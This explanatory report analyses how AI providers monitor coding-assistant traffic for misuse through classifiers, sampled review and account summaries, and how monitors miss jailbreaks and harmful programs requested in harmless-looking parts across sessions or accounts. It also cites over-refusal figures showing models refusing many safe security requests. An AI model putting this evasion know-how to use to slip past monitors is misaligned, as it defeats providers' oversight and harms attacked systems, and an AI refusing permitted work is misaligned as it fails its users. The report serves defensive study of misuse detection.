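# Detecting misuse of AI coding assistants by sampled review, and what happens when harmful code is requested in parts

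## What providers look for in coding traffic, and why it is hard to see

AI coding assistants, such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, write, edit or run code for a user. The companies that run the underlying models (providers) forbid customers from using them to build malware or break into computer systems, and they monitor traffic for customers who do so anyway. Automated systems flag requests, conversations or accounts as possible misuse. Nobody can read everything, so a model or a person then looks closely at only a share of the activity, a process called sampled review.

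Misuse review concerns customers who want harmful code, whether they ask for it directly or use a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past the model's safeguards. A coding assistant can also harm an innocent customer, for instance when it opens a web page and follows instructions an attacker has hidden there. Banning that customer's account would punish the victim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, treats this "indirect" prompt injection as a separate problem with separate tests.

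### One scanner, two users

A network scanner is a program that tries a range of addresses and lists the machines that respond. A system administrator might ask a coding assistant for one because she suspects that forgotten, unpatched machines are still running on her company's network. An intruder who has stolen a password for the same network might ask for one to find out what he can reach. Both can receive identical code. The cases differ in whether the network's owner agreed to the scan and in what each person does with the list, neither of which can be determined from the code.

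This is a dual-use request, meaning that the answer helps both defenders and attackers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for Codex developers, lists large-scale scanning, malware analysis and penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weak points) as work that protects systems but can also damage them. For riskier dual-use work, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, distinguishes legitimate from harmful cases by asking "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" OpenAI's policy similarly counts dual-use activity as abuse when the user has malicious intent or lacks authorisation.

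A prompt is poor evidence of misuse. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) compared two requests for identical actions that differed only in their preamble. Three leading models refused one and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues prefer to judge a request by its technical substance: how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much damage the attack could do, and how often legitimate users need the same help. This works for requests that legitimate users rarely make, such as searching a company's storage for credentials and then deleting the logs. It helps much less with a request for a scanner, which administrators need routinely.

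Models that refuse whatever looks doubtful can also refuse safe requests. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 tasks built around known vulnerabilities. Five of the seven closed models (those whose providers keep the weights private) refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The line between safe and risky is also uncertain. Three security experts rated how close each proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real, would bring an attacker to a working attack. Even with detailed guidelines, two experts' ratings fell on the same side of the line in 82.4% of comparisons.

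Providers therefore also look for authorisation outside the prompt. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised on October 6, 2026, individuals show a government photo ID. In-house teams that test their employer's systems by attacking them must confirm that someone with authority over those systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic then knows who is asking, but it still has to rely on the user's word that the owner consented to a particular scan.

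### From prompt to ban

The assistant sends the administrator's request to the provider's servers, along with any files and earlier messages it includes. The provider's first safeguard is the model's training. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained that coding model to help fully with low-risk dual-use requests, leave out the riskiest details on high-risk ones, and refuse requests for things like malware creation and credential theft. It would probably help with a scanner for one office network. This safeguard has become harder to bypass since February. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers chose those prompts to be difficult, so the percentages don't show how the models handle ordinary traffic.

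The next safeguard is the real-time classifier, a separate model that checks a prompt or an answer as it happens and can block it. OpenAI built two tiers for GPT-5.3-Codex. A fast classifier checks only whether the content is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower reasoning model sorts it into OpenAI's threat categories and determines whether the user may see the answer. Providers can also respond without blocking. OpenAI reroutes suspicious traffic to a model with weaker cyber skills. Anthropic can steer the reply away from harm by adding a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words (*Building safeguards for Claude*, 2025). For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations and can stop an answer partway through.

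If the administrator also lets the assistant run the scanner, the model issues a tool call, which is an instruction to execute a command, and receives the command's output as new input. OpenAI's monitor covers tool calls as well as prompts and answers, so the provider gets another chance to intervene after the model writes the program and before it runs.

Some requests get past all of this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent about ten hours attacking GPT-5.3-Codex with the reasoning monitor set to block. It found a single-message jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cyber requests when allowed up to 200 tries per request. A provider that keeps records may notice so many repeated attempts.

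Offline monitoring is the analysis of stored activity after the assistant has answered. It cannot withdraw the answer, but it allows time for analysis and can examine several exchanges together. Anthropic, for example, summarises interactions and searches the summaries for behaviour that looks like a violation "only in aggregate". At OpenAI, a Codex session that the reasoning monitor flags goes on to further automated analysis and, in certain high-risk cases, to a human reviewer. OpenAI also keeps a record of strikes for each account. Depending on the case, it sends a warning, restricts access to the strongest cyber capabilities, or suspends or bans the account. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators work out what the person was doing and how the company uses their findings to improve its classifiers.

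### Requests, sessions and accounts

Request-level review covers one exchange at a time. It is fast enough to run before the user sees the response, and it can catch an explicit request for ransomware. But it can't detect that a user asking for a scanner asked for help with stolen passwords ten minutes earlier.

Session-level review covers a whole conversation, so it shows the order of the requests and any change of direction. When the user opens a new session, the review starts again without the evidence from the earlier one. *Magnet* (2026) observes that many common detection systems rely on the assumption that a harmful request will appear within a single conversation.

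Account-level review covers everything one account has done, over weeks if necessary, so a reviewer can see repetition and escalation. This review is slow because a pattern takes time to form, and the provider has to store the traffic. People can also hold more than one account. The detector in *Magnet* follows a single user ID and does not cover attackers who spread their activity over several.

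In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) hid simulated attacks among ordinary coding and chat traffic and had a monitor score one context at a time. At modest false-alarm rates, it caught nearly every attack that stayed within one context. When the attack was split into requests that each looked harmless and spread over several accounts, the monitor caught about 20%. The monitor was GPT-4.1 mini, a small and now old model. A stronger one might pick up fainter hints, but it still couldn't use evidence missing from its input.

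An account can also cover too many people, because a company that builds its own product on a provider's model may send thousands of customers' requests through one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user. Anthropic accepts similar IDs but doesn't require them, and it asks companies to scramble them cryptographically for privacy. If a company sends no IDs, a ban affects every user of its product.

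OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a relatively coarse tool. With GPT-5.3-Codex, it planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases, so that fewer legitimate developers would need to verify their identity to keep full access. By September 2026, however, its monitors were using more context for accounts it considers high-risk, and the model was refusing more of those users' requests. Most customers' requests are therefore checked with less context, and the broader check depends on an earlier signal having raised suspicion.

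### Recall, precision and base rate

Recall and precision measure how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real misuse that it flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real misuse. The base rate is a property of the traffic, the share of all activity that is misuse.

A hypothetical provider handles 100,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are misuse, a base rate of one in a thousand. Its detector flags 90 of those 100, a recall of 90%, and wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 legitimate sessions, or 999. Reviewers therefore receive 1,089 flags, of which only 90 are correct, a precision of about 8%. If 10,000 of the sessions were misuse instead, the same detector would correctly flag 9,000 and wrongly flag 900, and precision would rise to about 91% solely because misuse was more common.

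OpenAI has published figures for the reasoning monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex. The monitor had 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision on user prompts, and 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision on the model's answers, so fewer than one in four flagged answers were flagged correctly. OpenAI says that it accepted low precision in order to miss less. It also made the test set hard on purpose, using jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Live traffic has many easy innocent cases, which should produce fewer mistakes per session, but misuse is presumably much rarer there, which lowers precision. Without the live base rate, we can't tell whether precision is higher or lower in live traffic than in the test. Some content is also lost earlier, because OpenAI set the fast first classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content,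 and whatever it misses never reaches the reasoning monitor.

Low base rates also make detection harder in experiments. Brown and colleagues mixed in 10 or 100 innocent conversations for each harmful one, for example 27,200 innocent to 272 harmful. A monitor that pooled evidence across accounts did better than the ordinary monitor in this traffic, but its advantage shrank as the number of innocent conversations grew very large, as it would be for a provider with millions of users.

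### Why agents are harder to review than chat

A reviewer who reads a chat conversation sees everything the assistant gave the user. A coding agent, which plans its own steps and carries them out with tools, leaves a different kind of record.

Coding traffic is hard to review partly because sessions can be very long. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) introduced a coding model that works over millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) in a single task. It does this by compaction, which lets it continue across several context windows, each being the amount of text it can take in at once. When a US government centre tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model was still producing new findings after 50 million tokens or more and tens of hours of analysis. No person can read a session of that size, and an automatic reviewer also has to work from excerpts or summaries.

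Most of the record is also routine. An agent opens a file, changes a line, runs a test, reads the error and changes the line again. Hundreds of such steps may contain none that anyone would flag. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that content filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and far less well when harm emerges over a long sequence of actions with several tools. Code adds another difficulty, because a program's purpose may lie in how its files fit together. A single edit shows only a changed function, so a reviewer would have to reassemble the project as it stood at that moment to see what the program does.

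The provider may not have the whole project. Codex can work in a cloud container that OpenAI hosts, but when a customer uses it locally, the commands run on the customer's own computer and the files stay there. The provider receives what the assistant sends to the model, such as the files it opened and the edits it made. The customer can add code written by hand or found elsewhere and run the result later on a machine without an assistant, so the finished program may exist only on the customer's disk.

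Stricter classifiers do not remove these problems, and they soon affect honest programmers. When Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service with a stricter classifier, it acknowledged that the change flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI likewise warns that Astra's safeguards may wrongly pause long-running agent tasks or work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

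Agents make the reviewer's job easier in one respect. When a chat model writes a network scanner, the provider sees nothing further, but if an agent also runs the scanner, the provider can see which addresses it tried and which machines responded. Those may show whose network was scanned.

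## Microsoft's sampled review of flagged prompts

A provider with millions of records of agents' actions has to choose which ones to examine. Microsoft has documented how it makes this choice for Azure OpenAI, which sells OpenAI's models to companies that build their own products, including coding assistants. Microsoft does the monitoring because it runs these models in its own cloud and OpenAI can't see the customers' prompts. In October 2025, Microsoft widened part of this documentation to cover all "Azure Direct Models", a group of Azure-hosted models that includes OpenAI's.

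### From classification to suspension

A customer might repeatedly ask for ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Microsoft says classifiers first check each prompt and answer for several categories of harm and assign a severity level to any they find. Azure can also block content as it passes through, at thresholds that customers can adjust. Abuse monitoring uses the classifiers' results to judge the customer's behavior over time.

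Algorithms then look for patterns and score them by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, the direction of the trend and whether the behaviour looks intentional. A customer who asks for ransomware once would probably score lower than one who gets a refusal and then tries a series of jailbreaks. Microsoft explained in March 2024 that the system analyses each "resource", meaning one customer's deployment of the service. One developer's ransomware requests may therefore appear among the ordinary work of everyone else who shares the resource. At the same time, Microsoft described a separate tool for finding abusive individuals among a customer's own users.

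The system may sample flagged prompts and answers for review. By default, a large language model reviews them and confirms or rejects the earlier analysis. Microsoft doesn't store the text for this step or train models on it. Because the sample consists of prompts and answers, the reviewing model may receive the ransomware requests without the weeks of work around them. Anthropic's summaries of whole accounts would give the model more context.

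An authorised Microsoft employee may read the material and confirm or correct the classification when the reviewing model's confidence is too low in a complex case, or when the automated system is unavailable. The employee works from a secured computer, needs a manager's temporary approval, and retrieves individual requests by their ID numbers. Reviewers can open only content that the system has already flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there.

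Human reviewers therefore mostly see cases the model could not classify with confidence. If the model confidently misclassifies a case, for instance by labeling part of a ransomware program as ordinary encryption code, the documented process has no step that sends it to a person.

When the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. Unless the abuse is severe or recurring, the customer usually gets a chance to explain it or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access if the customer doesn't respond adequately or the abuse continues. The email helps a company find and remove a user who has misused its product, but it also warns a guilty customer that Microsoft has noticed the abuse.

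### What Microsoft leaves out

Microsoft doesn't document how many customers the system flags, what share of the flagged material goes to review, or how often the review confirms misuse. Outsiders therefore can't estimate recall or precision for Azure, whereas OpenAI at least published test figures for its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor.

Microsoft also doesn't explain how it draws the sample. It could pick flagged items at random or start with the highest scores, and one method can find several times as many offenders as the other.

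Another important gap for coding assistants is that Microsoft doesn't explain how its classifiers treat code, including dual-use code such as a function that encrypts a folder. It describes classifiers that detect harmful text and images, and it gives repeated jailbreak attempts as an example of intentional abuse.

The storage period has become less clear over time. The September 2024 version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* stated that the company stored all prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Microsoft added review by AI models to the documentation that November, and by February 2025 the 30-day statement had disappeared. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, a user named Simon (2025) asked about this, and a moderator employed by Microsoft replied that the 30-day period still applied.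 The newer documentation mentions a data store for human review but gives no time limit. It also doesn't make clear whether unflagged prompts ever enter that store, which matters for checking what the classifiers missed.

### Customers who are exempt from human review

Some customers can apply for "modified abuse monitoring". If Microsoft approves, it stops storing their prompts and answers for abuse monitoring, so people can't review them. AI models may still check the content as it passes through. If they detect signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. To recognise recurring abuse without stored prompts, Microsoft would need some other record, such as a count of earlier flags, but it doesn't describe one.

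Microsoft restricts the exemption to customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and it may apply stricter criteria for some advanced models.

Microsoft acknowledges that without human review, "detection of potential abuse may be less accurate", but it doesn't estimate by how much. The errors could go either way, since a human reviewer might have cleared an innocent customer or confirmed a guilty one. Microsoft tells exempt customers to be ready to answer its notices to avoid an interruption. In effect, the customer has to supply the context a reviewer would otherwise have found in the prompts. An honest company can do this from its own logs, but Microsoft has few ways to check a dishonest company's explanation.

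One argument for the exemption is that some customers handle data they have no right to share. A hospital's coding assistant might open patient records while it repairs a database, and a law firm's might read confidential client documents. In 2024, Microsoft offered the exemption for sensitive or legally regulated data when harmful use was unlikely. Storing the data is also risky, because a thief can steal the copy and a court can demand it.

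Customers don't always realise that anyone might read their prompts. eDiscovery Today's *Microsoft Employees Might Review* (2024) reports that Casey Flaherty had assumed relying on Microsoft for AI was the same as relying on it for cloud storage, but concluded after reading the terms that he was wrong. Microsoft has since had a similar concern as a customer. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) describes reports that Microsoft limited its employees' use of the model while its lawyers examined Anthropic's requirement to keep prompts and outputs for at least 30 days.

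These are good reasons to keep people from reading a hospital's prompts, but weaker reasons to assume that its account needs less monitoring. A customer with a Microsoft account team is known to the company, but that doesn't show what each employee or end user does with the model.

OpenAI is trying to analyse patterns of use without its staff reading the content. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), the company previewed Private Safety Processing in August and planned to begin the rollout in September. For customers whose prompts OpenAI doesn't retain, its existing safeguards examine each request separately. The new system looks for patterns across related requests. Those requests stay on the customer's infrastructure or, under a planned option, on OpenAI's infrastructure with encryption keys that the customer controls.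 OpenAI receives only a signal indicating the type of suspected activity. The customer can investigate with its own records and share some of them to appeal. The system could recover much of the information a provider loses by examining requests one at a time, but OpenAI would still depend on the customer for the evidence needed to check a flag.

### What Google and Amazon keep

Google's rules depend on how a customer reaches its models. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* covers business customers. When automated classifiers detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google Cloud may log the prompts. For models that it doesn't designate as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI", it keeps these logs for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may assess the flagged prompts. Customers with a negotiated Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging, and others can ask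 to opt out. Google's *Abuse monitoring* covers developers who use the Gemini API. Google keeps their prompts, context and answers for 55 days, and its staff may review a project that consistently shows suspicious activity.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several companies' models through its Bedrock service, and what it keeps depends on the model. As late as June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described a fully automated process in which nobody reviewed prompts or answers and AWS didn't store them. AWS now keeps flagged traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days for automated analysis. It keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review flagged traffic.

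Under the settings described in AWS's *Data retention*, customers must explicitly permit human review before they can use either of those two Claude models on Bedrock. The older Claude Opus 4.8 is still available with no data retention. AWS reviews the content itself and doesn't pass it to Anthropic, so if someone uses Claude through both companies, neither has a complete record of their use.

Amazon appears to have made a similar change for Kiro, its coding assistant. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that Amazon may now keep Kiro users' inputs and outputs and have people review them when the user selects certain models. AWS and Microsoft both make review harder to avoid for some of their more advanced models. Eligible AWS customers can still use Fable 5 without retention until December 31, 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them keep the retained data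 in their own storage under their own encryption keys.

### Choosing which 500 accounts to review

The value of a sample depends on how the provider selects it. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 1,000,000 accounts, and the holders of 100 of them misuse the service. Its classifier flags 90 of those 100 accounts (90%) and wrongly flags 9,999 of the other 999,900 (1%). Its precision is therefore 90 out of 10,089 flagged accounts, or about 0.9%.

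Reviewers have time to examine 500 accounts. For simplicity, assume that they always recognise misuse when they see it.

| Where the 500 accounts come from | Accounts in the pool | Misusing accounts in the pool | Expected number found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All accounts, at random | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Flagged accounts, at random | 10,089 | 90 | 4.5 |
| The 1,000 flagged accounts with the highest risk scores, at random | 1,000 | 60 | 30 |

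If the reviewers pick from the flagged accounts at random, each account has about a 5% chance of being selected, so they can expect to find 4.5 of the 90 offenders. Without the classifier, they would have to pick from all accounts, and the same number of reviews would usually find no offenders.

Suppose the provider also gives each flagged account a risk score, based on signals such as the severity of the requests and the number of jailbreak attempts, and 60 of the 90 offenders are among the 1,000 accounts with the highest scores. Reviewing 500 of those accounts would find about 30 offenders. Reviewers would need to examine about 3,360 flagged accounts picked at random to find the same number.

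Microsoft's pattern scores could support this kind of selection. Its tool for detecting abusive users similarly combines the results of several models into a score for each user, then selects the users above a threshold or at the top of the ranking.

However, risk-weighted review can miss offenders with lower scores. In the example, reviewers who examine only the top 1,000 will miss 30 offenders. Those 30 may also differ from the offenders the reviewers find. If the score depends heavily on jailbreak attempts, it will be higher for clumsy offenders than for those whose requests look routine. The score will then seem to work well based on the confirmed cases, because the reviewers never examine the cases on which it fails.

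The top 1,000 accounts also give a misleading estimate of misuse among all flagged accounts. Of those 1,000, 6% are offenders. A provider that applied this rate to all 10,089 flagged accounts would estimate about 605 offenders, when there are 90. A random sample of the flagged accounts finds few offenders, but the share it finds is, on average, the true share, so the provider can use it to measure the classifier's precision.

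A provider could split its review between 450 accounts from the top 1,000 and 50 chosen at random from the other 9,089 flagged accounts. It would expect to find 27 offenders in the first group, only three fewer than before, and usually none in the second. Because each account in the second sample represents about 182 accounts, finding one offender there would produce an estimate of about 182 low-scoring offenders, six times the true number. The estimate is correct on average, but it varies too much to be useful until the provider has collected many such samples.

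### Checking the accounts that nobody flagged

A sample of flagged accounts cannot show how many offenders the classifier missed. To find out, the provider has to examine accounts it has no reason to suspect.

In the example, 10 of the 989,911 unflagged accounts are misusing the service. The provider carefully reviews 3,000 of the unflagged accounts, chosen at random, and finds no misuse. If the true rate of misuse were 0.1%, a sample of this size would contain no cases only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). The provider can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate, so it may have missed as many as 990 offenders among all the unflagged accounts.

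The true number is 10, so the bound is about 99 times too high. With 10 offenders among nearly a million accounts, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 97% chance of including none of them.

This leaves the classifier's recall almost unknown. The clean audit is consistent with a recall of 100%, if the classifier missed nobody, or about 8%, if it flagged 90 offenders and missed 990.

A larger sample would narrow the range, but the provider would need to review about 29,000 accounts, and find them all clean, to lower the bound to roughly 100 missed offenders. Ruling out more than 10 would take about 236,000 clean reviews, nearly a quarter of all unflagged accounts. At 50 reviews a day, even 3,000 would take 60 days, and the offenders might have changed their behaviour by then.

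A random audit is still good at detecting a large failure. If the classifier had missed 5,000 offenders, the 3,000 reviews would find about 15 of them, enough to show the provider that something was badly wrong. The audit could also reveal a kind of misuse that the classifier cannot detect, which reviewing flagged accounts would not do.

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise misuse. If they recognise only half of the misuse cases they open, the upper bound doubles to about 0.2%, or nearly 2,000 accounts. The assumption is doubtful for code because a reviewer may have only part of a project, and it would be even more doubtful if someone split a program across harmless-looking requests.

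A provider that wants to catch as many offenders as possible should spend most of its reviews on the highest-risk accounts. To estimate how many it misses, it also needs a large random sample of unflagged accounts. Microsoft doesn't document any such sampling. Its human reviewers can't open content unless the system has flagged it or linked it to a suspicious pattern, and its automated review samples from the same material. AWS has the data to check for missed misuse of Fable 5, because it stores all of that model's traffic for up to 30 days. AWS's retention rules allow staff to review any request to the model, but its abuse-detection policy mentions human review only for flagged traffic.

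## Anthropic's summaries of whole accounts

Microsoft's classifiers rate individual prompts and answers, and its algorithms then look for patterns in the ratings. Anthropic considered this kind of monitoring insufficient for computer use, a feature it launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer, for instance by clicking buttons on websites. Anthropic added hierarchical summarisation, in which a language model summarises each exchange and then summarises the summaries. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. By August 2025, Anthropic was also using the method to look for harmful cyber activity.

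### Why a score for each exchange is not enough

A user who asks Claude to click a button on a web page may be testing the page for an employer, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier scores each exchange for how harmful it looks, and a single click looks harmless in both cases.

If a tester and a fraudster each make 5,000 such requests, the provider may end up with two identical lists of low scores. An average, a total, a count of high scores or any other calculation will then give the same result for both accounts. The classifier discarded the details that distinguish them, such as which page the user opened and whose advertisement he clicked.

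Classifiers also tend to find only the harms they were trained to find, which is a problem for a new product whose misuse nobody has seen yet. People could look for new harms by reading unflagged traffic, but Sumers and colleagues consider this impractical at Anthropic's scale and a potential threat to privacy. Instead, they give the summarising model a list of possible harms and tell it to flag anything else that is overtly harmful. In one case, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover.

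### From one exchange to an account report

The first summary covers one exchange, meaning all the input the model received and all the output it produced. This can amount to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images. A model condenses it into a few hundred tokens of text with a fixed structure, including what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the languages used. Anthropic keeps the summariser's exact instructions secret to make it harder to attack.

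Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single context window. For example, 500 summaries of 300 tokens each total 150,000 tokens, which is shorter than some single exchanges. A model reads the summaries together, usually one user's at a time, and writes a report on the whole pattern of use. The report breaks the activity down by type, analyses the possible harms and cites representative exchanges.

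The model also assigns a harm rating, which Anthropic uses to decide which accounts a person should examine. The model's instructions define several tiers of harm and give examples of each.

That person, a member of Anthropic's Safeguards team, reads the account report first. If she agrees that it points to a violation, she reads the cited exchanges to check that the report describes them accurately, then reads a random sample of the user's exchanges. The random sample gives her a view of the account that doesn't depend on the model's choice of examples. If she confirms the violation, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

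Anthropic used the reports alongside its classifiers, which continued to screen for expected harms such as the creation of social media accounts. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The method therefore detected real misuse, but of a kind much easier to recognise than an intrusion.

### How Clio differs

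Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") is another Anthropic system that summarises conversations. It groups similar conversations from many users into topics, so Anthropic can see what people use Claude for without reading individual chats. Its findings have informed research on subjects such as Claude's emotional impact on users. Hierarchical summarisation, by contrast, examines individual users in depth and automatically flags possible harm. Only the Safeguards team uses it.

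When someone requests a program in parts, Clio would probably place the parts under different topics, because each request concerns a different programming task. An account report could bring them together. If several accounts each request one part, a report on any one account will lack the other parts. Clio might help if the accounts make unusually similar requests, but parts of one program need not resemble each other.

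### Testing the summaries

Members of the Safeguards team compared summaries with the original computer-use exchanges, some from real customers and some from internal testers attempting misuse. They rated whether each summary was accurate, with nothing invented, and complete, with nothing important left out. The possible ratings were "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" and "No".

The raters judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough and 98% complete enough to determine harm. Both figures include summaries rated "Mostly", which could have minor errors or omissions. An updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, wrote the summaries. Current models would probably do better, but a summary of a few hundred tokens would still leave out most of a long coding exchange.

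These percentages apply to summaries of single exchanges. Sumers and colleagues found the account reports "highly reliable indicators of usage patterns", but acknowledged that their quality is harder to measure. They calculated precision and recall for the account-level harm ratings and revised the model's instructions to improve both, but did not publish the results.

Recall is also difficult to measure because of how Sumers and colleagues obtained the correct answers. Reviewers read the account report first and opened the exchanges only if it suggested a violation. If a report wrongly described a harmful account as harmless, the reviewer would probably have agreed, and the team would have counted the mistake as a correct rating. Checking the exchanges of accounts with clean reports could have revealed such mistakes, but the team does not describe doing this.

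### What Anthropic has disclosed since

Anthropic's most detailed recent figures on offline monitoring concern its own employees' use of Claude. Its February 2026 risk report covered automatic offline monitoring of Claude Code, but only for use inside the company. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reproduces the sampling rates from the August report. One monitor, based on Claude Opus 4.8, checked 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents and 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools. A second stage removed false alarms and passed about 50 records a week to researchers.

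This monitoring looks for misconduct by Claude rather than by a customer. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also reports what monitoring found about the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, describes an expansion of offline monitoring to most other internal work by AI agents. None of these figures gives the share of customers' coding sessions that Anthropic examines. The August risk report was unlikely to include it because cyber risks are not among the report's core threat models, as thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

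Anthropic keeps customers' traffic to Claude Fable 5 for 30 days. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies this by citing attacks that become visible only across many requests, such as espionage, data extortion and jailbreaking by sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. By default, Anthropic's employees cannot read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for instance after an automated flag, and Anthropic records every access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

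Stolen credentials are another reason to look at an account's history. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole one victim's AI API key (a code that gives software access to a model) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Such an account can contain both a company's legitimate work and an intruder's attacks. An average harm score could hide the attacks, but a report that separates the account's activity by type could reveal them.

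Some customers will soon be able to review such findings themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system that will analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, without requiring review by Anthropic's staff. The customer then investigates, as with the system that OpenAI previewed in August. However, if the customer's management is behind an attack, the flags will go to the people responsible for it.

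Anthropic also wants to automate investigations that now require people. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated on October 19, 2026, sets a goal of having a system by January 1, 2027 that can investigate patterns across many users and interactions with little or no human involvement. The first version will look for cyber attacks on some of Anthropic's products. The system could cover cases where several accounts each obtain one part of a program, but Anthropic does not say whether it will rely on hierarchical summaries.

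### What the first summary must keep

Suppose one account obtains the parts of a ransomware program in separate sessions. One part encrypts the files in a folder, and another deletes backup copies. Legitimate backup software does both, so neither request is suspicious by itself.

The first summariser reads each exchange separately. It might summarise one as "created a function to encrypt files" and another as "fixed a script that manages backups". Both summaries are accurate, and a rater who saw only one exchange could reasonably call its summary complete. But the second model receives them among 500 others, with little to indicate that they are connected or that the user is building anything worse than a backup tool.

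To recognise the program, the second model would need more specific information:

| Detail from the original exchange | What it could help the second model determine |
|---|---|
| Which copies the script deletes | Whether it removes old backups or all of them |
| Which folders and machines the code acts on | Whether both parts affect the same files |
| Names and file formats shared with other code | Whether the parts belong to one program |
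| Where the encryption key goes | Whether the owner of the files can recover them |
| Whether the assistant ran the code, and where | Whether the user tested it on his own machine or used it on someone else's |

The structure that Sumers and colleagues describe clearly covers the last of these, because the summary includes real-world outcomes. It also includes the user's intent, but the summariser can only infer a harmless intent from a request that looks harmless. Whether the summary includes the other details depends on Anthropic's secret instructions, which may differ for coding and for computer use.

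Longer summaries would preserve more detail, but fewer would fit into the context window. If each grew from 300 to 1,500 tokens, the same 150,000 tokens would hold 100 summaries instead of 500. The two parts of the program would then be more likely to land in different batches, so no model would read them together. A detector could save space by keeping only a list of the capabilities an account has obtained, as *Magnet* does.

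The 98% completeness figure is less reassuring for split code than for a click farm. The second model can recognise a click farm from thousands of similar summaries even if many are incomplete, but a split program may leave only one summary of each part. If a program had 20 parts and each summary independently had a 98% chance of being complete, all 20 would be complete only about 67% of the time (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). The second model might not need all 20, but the true chance for each part is probably below 98%, because the raters judged one exchange at a time and could not notice a missing detail that mattered only in combination with another exchange.

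The human reviewer can't easily make up for this loss. If the second model misses the connection, it won't cite the exchanges that show it. The reviewer draws a random sample only if the account report already looks suspicious, and a sample of 20 out of 500 exchanges would have only about a 12% chance of including any of three relevant ones.

Parts requested within one session are easier to connect, because a coding assistant often sends earlier messages along with a new request. A single exchange can therefore contain several parts, and the first summariser can read them together in full.

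Hierarchical summarisation still has an advantage over a cheaper design that Anthropic outlined in October 2024 in its plans for stronger safeguards. In that design, a small model scans the traffic and triggers a more capable one if it finds anything suspicious. A harmless-looking part of a program would probably never reach the capable model. With hierarchical summarisation, the second model receives at least a short description of that part, but the provider also has to pay for a model to summarise harmless traffic.

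The provider can also recover lost details if it keeps the original exchanges. When an account report contains a weak hint, such as repeated work on encryption and backups, a model could go back and read those exchanges in full. Anthropic has used retained records in a similar way after a different failure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a setting that left contractors' traffic without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons for eleven months, and also stopped the system from recording flags. After discovering the problem, Anthropic ran a new classifier over the retained transcripts. The classifier flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate testing, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

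## How Anthropic and OpenAI decide which security requests to block

Unlike a later review of stored traffic, real-time classifiers can withhold code from the customer, but they need rules about which security requests to block. Anthropic has published detailed rules for Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI has published a shorter set for GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Four categories of security work

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to sort security requests into four categories. Several of the examples involve an exploit, which is code that uses a vulnerability to break into a system.

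| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, tampering with logs, moving stolen data off its owner's machines | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, spreading from one compromised machine to others | Block for now |
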